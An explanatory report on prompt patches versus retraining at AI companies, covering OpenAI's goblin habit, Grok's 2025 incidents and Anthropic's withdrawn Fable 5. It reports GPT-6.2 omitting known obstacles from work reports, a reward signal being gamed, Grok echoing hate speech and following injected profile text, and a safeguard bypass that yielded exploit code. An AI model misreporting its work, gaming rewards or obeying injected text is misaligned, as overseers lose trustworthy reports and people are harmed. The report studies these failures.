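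With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and employees and users both noticed. This time the company found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered, each with its own instructions. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Per response, the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

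The Nerdy prompt explained some of this. It described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the passages OpenAI published do not mention creatures, and the word had become more common from one model to the next. The company suspected that its training was amplifying the habit.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because subjects that naturally bring up goblins, such as fantasy games, might score differently for other reasons. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers containing those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

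OpenAI wanted playful writing but unintentionally rewarded goblin metaphors, presumably because the scoring system rated them as playful. The model then learned to use them.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy's answers, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, the company measured how often the model used the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. All of ChatGPT's personalities share one set of weights, so adjusting the weights for one personality can change the others.

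The spread probably continued through reused text. Companies often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. Some of the highly rated answers mentioned goblins. A model trained on them became more likely to mention goblins, and its answers could in turn become examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

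OpenAI's explanation fits several independent observations, but the company has not published the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward and count its mentions of goblins. Later events support the explanation. Mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first brought it out.

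To fix the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the source. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they started testing that model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex's prompt as a stopgap until the training fix reached later models. OpenAI gave no figure for how well either the instruction or the training fix worked.

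OpenAI also published a short command for people who wanted the goblins back. It copies Codex's instructions from the user's computer, deletes any line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. This can bring them back because the instruction had only suppressed them.

The habit was harmless and unusually easy to study, because an engineer can count mentions of goblins with a text search. A reward signal that slightly favored flattery or false confidence could spread those habits by the same route, but engineers couldn't detect them by searching for a single word.

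### Grok 4 and the limits of instructions

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used its system prompt to counter a more serious tendency. Soon after it released Grok 4, users found that the model often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes one case that Willison reproduced. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts and cited his position in its reasoning. It did no such search when asked about the best type of mango.

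The system prompt had not asked for this. It told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of contentious topics. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his views as a guide to its own. xAI later gave much the same explanation. Small changes in wording also affected the behavior. If the user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, the answer was longer and drew on a range of sources.

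By July 13, xAI had written in a comment in the prompt that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company was already treating its new instructions as temporary. Two days later it announced further edits. According to Willison (2025), the most relevant was a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", which told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

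Another edit dealt with Grok's surname. The model has none, so when people asked for it, Grok searched the web and found a meme that came from its antisemitic posts the week before. xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources on its own identity, behavior or preferences, and to avoid searching for them, later adding "even when asked". This should stop Grok from picking up an identity from a meme. Followed literally, it would also stop Grok from looking up accurate news reports about its behavior when a user wanted them, an awkward side effect in a product that xAI promotes as truth-seeking.

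xAI's statement did not say how often Grok had searched for Musk's views before the edits, or how often it did so afterwards. A line that forbids relying on his beliefs probably reduces the searches. It is harder to know whether it makes the answers independent, because a model can lean toward a position it learned in training without looking anything up.

Musk was pessimistic about this method. In a July 12 post on X, which Maginative (2025) reproduces, he complained about how hard it was to keep Grok away from both political extremes. He had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", he wrote, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, the large general model on which the product is built. He expected the next foundation model to be much better. A few hours of editing by one person is not a careful test, and Musk has his own view of what counts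 as garbage, but his practical point is plausible. Political balance involves many small judgments about which facts to mention and whom to believe, and a few sentences of instruction can't settle them all in advance.

Instructions have worked better against narrower faults. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to OpenAI's safety report, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions the company added to Codex substantially reduce these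 omissions.

Getting a model to mention a missing file is probably easier than making it politically fair. The desired behavior can be described in one sentence, it matters mainly at one point in the job, and the model already has the information it needs. But Codex's instructions apply only in Codex, so a business that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 through the API has to notice the problem and write its own instructions.

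### A retraining fix with published measurements

Companies rarely publish enough to show how well retraining has worked. The best-documented case is OpenAI's October 2025 update for conversations with people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process and gives results from several kinds of measurement.

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the kinds of conversation that worried it, describing good and bad responses. Outside clinicians reviewed the approach, wrote ideal answers and rated different models' answers. OpenAI then post-trained the model again with this material and compared the result with the August version. Seven weeks separated the two versions, and the clinicians' work had taken a few months.

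OpenAI ran its automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o on about 1,800 responses in total.

| Subject | Acceptable answers, August version | Acceptable answers, October version | Clinicians' estimate of the fall in bad answers since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
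| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

By the automated measure, unacceptable answers in the first row fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, an impressive reduction of almost nine-tenths. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement. The two measures have different starting points, so they shouldn't be expected to match. But the automated scores are also less trustworthy because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, and a model can get better at satisfying a guide than at helping people. The clinicians' judgments were imperfect too, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even a fall of 40 or 50 percent in bad answers would be a considerable achievement.

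OpenAI's headline claim of 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses draws on estimates from real use. This improvement is harder to attribute to retraining alone, because around the same time the company sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the improvement to both the new model and additional safeguards. Sensitive conversations are also very rare, and OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures significantly. It estimated, for example, that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The tests on fixed sets of conversations are better evidence of retraining's effect, since both versions of the model answered the same questions.

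OpenAI also built a set of long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed above 95 percent reliability in them. Retraining should have its greatest advantage over a prompt patch in such conversations. An instruction given at the start can lose influence as the user and the model add more text, but the model uses the same retrained weights to compute every word.

The side effects were small. The update raised scores in 12 of the 13 categories of prohibited content in the safety tests that OpenAI published alongside it, including several that have little to do with distress, such as sexual exploitation. The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. Some of this may be due to chance or to other changes that OpenAI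 made between August and October. But a company that tested only the behavior it was trying to repair would miss a slight loss of factual accuracy.

A fix for rare conversations should not affect ordinary ones. OpenAI checked this when it later developed "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognize a risk that becomes clear only over time. It reported that in everyday chats, responses with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them.

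### When each method suits

A prompt patch makes most sense when a fault is urgent and engineers can describe the behavior they want in a sentence or two. It is also the natural fix when an earlier instruction caused the fault, as in Claude Code, or when a model's replacement is months away. Companies should be more careful with patches that only save money or improve style. Users could have put up with a wordy Opus 4.7 for another week while Anthropic ran more tests.

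Retraining is better suited to faults of judgment, especially those that develop over a long conversation. It is also better when many customers use the model through the API, where the company's own prompt doesn't apply. A rollback may be faster than retraining or a careful round of prompt edits, but it needs an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had no obvious version to return to when its models kept mentioning goblins, because the habit had been growing since at least GPT-5.1.

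Before retraining, a company needs to know what caused the behavior. If OpenAI had trained another model with the Nerdy reward and the same recycled examples, that model would probably have produced more goblins. A company also needs a measure of success that differs from the reward used in training. The clinicians' ratings came closer to this than the automated scores did.

The two methods often work best in sequence. The company patches the prompt to limit the harm, investigates, retrains the model, and then removes the patch. An instruction written for one model may worsen the next one's behavior, and leaving it in place can hide the fact that retraining failed. Engineers therefore have to test the retrained model without the old instruction to find out whether the problem is fixed. This last step is easy to neglect, because the instruction seems harmless once complaints have stopped.

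## When the change was the fault: Grok in February, May and July 2025

Anthropic's 25-word limit made Claude Code slightly worse at programming for four days. In 2025, three quick changes to xAI's chatbot Grok did more serious harm. After the February change, Grok disregarded sources critical of the company's owner. After the May change, it brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, and after the July change, it praised Hitler.

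All three changes affected Grok on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that users can tag @grok in a post and that the bot often replies publicly in under 450 characters. Anyone following the conversation can read a bad answer, copy it and provoke the bot into going further, whereas a bad answer in a private chat usually reaches one person.

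### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company. When they asked who deserved the death penalty, the model named Donald Trump and Musk. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder who led xAI's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". As a quick fix, xAI added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok was also naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X.

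VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes another instruction, which an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted in screenshots on February 23. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In a post that the Latin Times reproduces, Walls wrote that the instruction came from the part of the prompt that returns search results. The edit therefore affected the evidence Grok used for its answers, and a user who saw only the finished answer could easily have mistaken the missing sources for a lack of evidence. Others found the instruction by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and then reading its displayed reasoning.

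Babuschkin confirmed the edit the same day. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added that Musk was not involved. In a separate post, he described the employee as someone from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

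Outsiders could confirm that the instruction had existed. They also had some evidence that it was gone, since Grok replied that Musk amplifies disinformation when Fortune questioned it for Nolan's February 24 article. Outsiders could not check who had written the instruction, who else knew, or how long it had been in place, because Babuschkin gave no starting date in the posts that news outlets quoted. It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the edit. Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, but The Decoder reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went out, which would mean a review took place and failed.

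Babuschkin saw the discovery as proof of openness. He wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected and that the system was "working as it should". The Decoder objected that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that this only kept the text from appearing in replies by accident. Users could in fact extract the prompt, and they might never have learned about the edit otherwise.

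Despite the reversal, The Decoder found by April 13 that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk or Trump as the biggest source of misinformation, even when its reporter rephrased the question. It took this consistency as a sign of deliberate change. That is plausible, but it's impossible to tell from answers alone whether a company has edited a prompt, retrained a model or adjusted its search.

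### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours afterwards, the bot answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. CNBC reporters got the same kind of answer when they tried it. When asked about a pitcher's pay, the bot gave a reply, quoted by Czopek, that didn't mention baseball.

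There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. Some of the replies were fairly balanced, and the one about the pitcher noted that South African courts had rejected the claim. Users noticed the edit mainly because the subject was out of place. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, it would probably have lasted longer.

xAI posted an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how the edit got through. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI also left unexplained how an unauthorized person could have such extensive access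 without anyone noticing at first.

The phrase "rogue employee", often used for the incident, came from one of Grok's replies. In its statement, xAI did not say who made the edit, though it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Grok had no independent knowledge of the internal investigation and may have been paraphrasing the company's post. Its descriptions of its own instructions were also unreliable. In February it correctly reported the instruction about Musk and Trump, but in May it told CNBC that it had no instructions to promote "white genocide".

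The motive remains unknown. Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, and the Trump administration had resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States days earlier. VentureBeat suggested the edit could have been a political stunt, an unhappy employee's statement or a failed experiment. xAI has published nothing that rules out any of these.

The edit's full effects are uncertain too. In mid-May the bot wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around six million Jews, and later blamed a programming error. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributes both problems to the unauthorized edit, while Czopek treats them as separate incidents. xAI's statement mentions only one political topic, so it doesn't obviously cover the Holocaust replies.

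### July: two changes in two days

By the summer Musk was complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. On Sunday, July 6, xAI edited the prompt it had been publishing since May. It added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the edit to Monday, but NPR and later testing by the New York Times support the Sunday date. The Times testing also found that Grok's answers had moved to the right.

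The second change was not public. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that runs before the model receives a post. The update restored old instructions that the company had retired but not deleted, and these affected how the bot interpreted users' posts. xAI described this in an apology late on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

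The results appeared on July 8. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in the Texas floods, and Grok's replies presented the surname as part of a pattern among Jewish activists. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later described the methods of the Holocaust approvingly. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts prompted it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

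The bot also harmed at least one bystander. It said a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths in Texas and tagged an X account as hers. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods. The account seemed to have no connection to the woman, and it later disappeared from X.

xAI stopped the bot's text replies on Tuesday afternoon. For a while it produced only images, and then nothing. By xAI's account the update was live for 16 hours, which would put the end at about 3 p.m. in California, or 6 p.m. on the East Coast. That fits what outsiders saw. Czopek reports that the Grok account condemned its earlier posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern time, and said about an hour later that xAI was removing them. In response to the posts, Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

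xAI looked for the cause using ablation, the method Anthropic later used on Claude Code's prompt, and identified three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The effect can compound, because a bot that matches the tone of a hateful thread adds another hateful post for its next reply to match.

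### Disputes over the July explanation

xAI blamed the revived instructions, but many observers blamed the public edit of July 6. NPR linked the behavior to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed on Tuesday. Since the company withdrew that line and the old code at about the same time, nobody outside could test them separately.

Some evidence favors xAI's version. The early complaints Quiroz-Gutierrez collected were about partisan answers, such as one saying that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". The praise of Hitler came after the code change. The line about political incorrectness also reappeared in the published prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. xAI evidently did not think the line was dangerous by itself. But instructions can interact, and permission to be politically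 incorrect may have worsened the effect of copying extremists' tone. xAI published its conclusions from the ablations without the results, so the size of each line's effect is unknown.

Musk gave a shorter explanation on July 9, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the replies that users baited Grok into giving, but it fits less well with Engadget's report that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting.

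Willison checked xAI's explanation against its published prompts and reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in their history. This is consistent with xAI's account of forgotten instructions hidden in code. Someone who read the public prompt on July 8 would therefore have found the new "politically incorrect" line and missed the one that xAI later blamed. People covering GPT-4o had made a similar mistake in April, when they blamed an instruction they could read for a fault that came from training.

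### How one edit reached everyone

None of the three changes altered the model's weights. *Groks instructies*, a personal website that copied xAI's July statement, quotes the company as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Because the bot used one shared prompt, xAI did not need a new model to put "white genocide" into thousands of conversations or to take it out again.

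A new model usually goes through more tests than an edit to its prompt. Even the GPT-4o update that failed in April had passed offline evaluations, expert trials and A/B tests. The person who edited Grok's prompt in May skipped review. In its July statement, xAI referred to a standard procedure for releasing changes to the bot, but that procedure did not catch the revived instructions.

As with Claude Code's length limit, careful reading probably would not have caught the problem. The revived instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging would look harmless to most reviewers, so xAI would have needed tests to expose the fault.

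The rarer a fault is, the more tests it takes to find. If it affects a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent test replies all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the May edit affected half of all replies. Ten test questions, which take a few minutes to run, would then have missed it about once in a thousand tries. Suppose instead that the July fault affected 1 percent of replies. A hundred tests would miss it 37 percent of the time, and the engineers would need about 300 to bring that down to 5 percent.

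The choice of test questions matters even more. The July instructions caused most of their harm in threads that were already hostile, so even a large set of polite questions might have shown nothing wrong. Tests for a bot on X have to include threads written by trolls. In February, testing might not have helped at all, because the edit apparently did what its author intended, and someone else at xAI had to see it and object.

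A company can also limit the damage by releasing a change gradually. If xAI had first used the July code for only 1 percent of requests, 16 hours of faulty service would have produced about as many bad replies as ten minutes at full scale. Those replies would still have embarrassed the company, but trolls would have had much less to exploit.

xAI could reverse the changes quickly for the same reason that they did damage quickly. It withdrew the February instruction on the day users exposed it, and the May edit lasted only several hours. But a reversal affects only future replies, so in July xAI had to delete the bot's old posts separately, after users had taken screenshots. Deleting a post also does not help someone the bot has already accused.

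### What each explanation says about xAI's controls

xAI gave a different explanation each time, and each points to a different weakness.

| Incident | xAI's explanation | Missing control | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee made the edit without asking | Approval by a second person | Whether reviewers saw the edit and missed it |
| May | Someone circumvented code review | A system that rejects unreviewed edits | Who did it, and how |
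| July | A code update revived old instructions | Tests of the complete text sent to the model | Why the bot ran for hours after staff noticed |

Blaming an employee explains only part of the failure, because the company decides what one employee can do. If Babuschkin's account is right, a fairly new employee could change what a public chatbot treated as evidence about the company's owner. The usual remedy is to require a second person's approval. This need not slow emergency fixes much, since a colleague can read a one-sentence edit in a few minutes.

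By May, xAI had a review process for prompts, but someone could get around it. Software that blocks any edit without a recorded approval is a much stronger safeguard than a rule that staff are expected to follow. Companies often keep an emergency route that skips the normal steps, which is reasonable if using it alerts several people at once. With an alert at 3:15 a.m., xAI might have ended the incident before most Americans were awake.

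Neither control would necessarily have prevented the July fault. Two engineers may have reviewed the code update and seen nothing wrong, because the harmful sentences were old ones that the new code only switched back on, but xAI has not said whether this happened. The full prompt exists only once software assembles it from several parts, so to catch the fault, reviewers would have had to inspect the assembled text or compare it with the previous day's version. Deleting retired instructions would have been simpler.

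*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, similarly concluded from the first two incidents that developers need strict procedures for introducing changes and testing their results. The July incident showed that these procedures have to cover the surrounding code as well as the prompt.

### xAI's promises and later incidents

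After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. In July, it said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse.

xAI has at least partly kept the first promise, and still lists a public collection called grok-prompts on its GitHub page. But the July incident showed that the collection could be incomplete. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating it inadequate, and wanted the published text to change automatically whenever the company put a new prompt into service. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files as templates, texts with gaps for software to fill in. Readers can't tell from a template what the software adds or whether xAI is using that version. Even so, reporters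 were able to write about the July 6 edit within a day or two because xAI had published it.

xAI's promise of better review is harder to judge. The July fault came from a code update, so it isn't evidence that someone again edited the prompt without review. xAI has not publicly described the new checks or let an outsider test them.

Round-the-clock monitoring did poorly in its first test. xAI said it noticed undesired responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, but the bot kept posting until about 3 p.m. If both times are Pacific, xAI took at least three hours to shut the bot down after noticing the problem. It would have lost little by suspending the bot at the first sign of praise for Hitler, because it could have looked for the cause with the bot offline.

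SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed the combined business SpaceXAI that August, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). The article also cites a report that at least 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger. Such departures make it more likely that nobody at the company remembers what a piece of old code does.

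In August 2026, Grok again repeated hateful text from X users. People put inflammatory statements in their profiles and got the bot to repeat them, including a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) repeats the bot's own explanation, prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The weakness resembles the one that xAI said it had fixed in July 2025, when its bot was too "susceptible to existing X user posts", but the 2026 reports describe manipulation by users and do not mention a faulty update.

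Days later, users of Grok Lite received strings of unrelated words in reply to ordinary requests. The company called this a rare temporary glitch and pointed to its status page, which showed every service fully operational with no incidents. A status page typically shows whether servers are responding, so it can miss faults in what they send. Some users said the nonsense continued after they refreshed the page, though TechCrunch reporters could not reproduce it. The company has not said whether a recent change caused the fault.

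The most serious later scandal came around the turn of 2026, when Grok complied with requests to undress real people in photographs, including children. Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories* that Musk had joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". xAI pledged to improve its safeguards, but in June 2026 International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated images on the platform.

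In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports their claim that the company designed a mode of Grok to produce them. If they are right, the fault lay in a product decision, and stricter review of prompt edits would not have prevented the harm, because reviewers would have been checking changes against a policy that allowed it.

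Former engineer Devin Kim makes a broader complaint in his own lawsuit. He alleges that xAI failed to put safety first in developing Grok and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If the case goes to trial, the evidence could show how xAI handled internal warnings in the months after it promised tighter controls.

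## Changes ordered by owners and governments

According to xAI, the edits to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 were unauthorized. Other edits had the support of the company's owner, Elon Musk. He complained publicly about some of Grok's answers and promised to fix them, and xAI changed the bot's instructions soon afterwards. Governments have also pressed companies to change their models, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

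### Musk's fixes to Grok

In 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The New York Times measured such shifts in an analysis it published that September, which The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. With each set of questions, they supplied a system prompt xAI had used on a particular date, which let them recreate the bot's earlier behavior. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked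 repeatedly and analyzed thousands of responses.

By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData, a website about statistics and charts.

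Grok's answers about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 changed between May and July. With the May 16 prompt, Grok responded that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". In June, its reply to an X user was that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim multiple studies support, and Musk promised to fix the response. With the July 6 prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, Grok answered that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The June and July answers could both be true, because one concerns deaths and the other the number of incidents, but they would leave a reader with opposite impressions of which side was more dangerous.

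This design is well suited to finding a cause because if two runs differ only in the system prompt, the prompt explains any consistent difference in the answers. xAI's successive updates provide more evidence. The first update after Grok praised Hitler moved its answers significantly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. When asked on July 8 how many genders there are, Grok said "potentially infinite". By July 11, when its new instructions were not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it said there were only two.

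The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the public bot's instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that most of the public bot's slant came from its instructions rather than its weights.

The tally of questions is weaker evidence than the comparison with Unprompted Grok and the timing of the edits. "More than half" and "about a third" of 41 could be as close as 21 and 14. If an edit with no political direction moved 35 answers at random, at least 21 would move right about 16 percent of the time. The tests also left out much of what shaped the bot's replies on X, such as the surrounding thread. A test that used only published prompts would have missed the old instructions that xAI revived by accident on July 7.

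The edits were least successful on social issues. The Decoder says those answers still leaned left, but the Times reports that they had moved left. The edits apparently pushed the bot away from the position Musk wanted. This may be because an instruction to distrust the media doesn't give a position on abortion, so the model relies on what it learned in training.

### An unexplained shift in Grok's web app

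The Times could run its tests because it had the old prompts, but outsiders had no such record for a change to Grok's web app a few months later. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several chatbots to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific passage from 0 to 100. The passage moved from mainstream ideas about evolution and kinship to the claim that migration and mixing erode a population's genetic continuity and the benefits of its cohesion. It followed arguments by Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist writer whom Grok had recommended as a reference in a conversation on X.

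The researchers also used two control statements. Every model gave a standard description of natural selection an average score of at least 95, and none gave more than 5 to the claim that children directly inherit traits their parents acquired. The models could therefore distinguish accepted from rejected biology when the difference was plain.

Grok 4's scores for Salter's argument changed abruptly in the app but not in the API:

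| Measure | October 27 to November 3, 2025 | November 8 to 11, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web app, mean score | 33.2 | 71.0 |
| Web app, standard deviation | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| Web app, range | 10 to 92 | 70 to 75 |
| API, mean score | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 38-point rise. The researchers ran each web test 15 times in later rounds. If they did the same here, the first mean has a standard error of about 8 points (30.6 divided by the square root of 15), and the rise is almost five times that.

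Scarso and colleagues infer that xAI changed the app's configuration, though xAI published no documentation of a change. They note that on November 7 Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The steady API scores suggest that the cause was specific to the app, which is consistent with a new prompt.

The shift could also have happened because xAI started sending web users to a Fast model, without any change to the prompt. When the researchers tested other versions through the API later that month, Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 70 and 75. The app's scores had settled in the same range. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how or why the shift happened.

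There is also no good evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to endorse Salter's argument. In February 2026, the app was running Grok 4.1 Fast and gave the passage a zero in 13 of 15 runs, while the same model scored it 75 through the API. The researchers regard the zeros as a malfunction, since versions of Grok that reasoned first gave moderate scores. Scores also differed between other companies' apps and APIs, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 15 through the API and 36 in its app. The study covers one passage and forced the models to answer with a bare number, so it provides little evidence about Grok's politics in general. It does show that a chatbot's score for a racial theory could more than double within two weeks without an explanation from the company.

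### The order to withdraw two Claude models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defense partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

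The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

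Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested on the same tasks could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and its competitors' GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's case is harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the security concern.

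Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. No company knows how to make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so withdrawing every model that has one narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise argues that requiring perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful advanced models. A better test would be how much a bypass lets attackers do that they could not already do.

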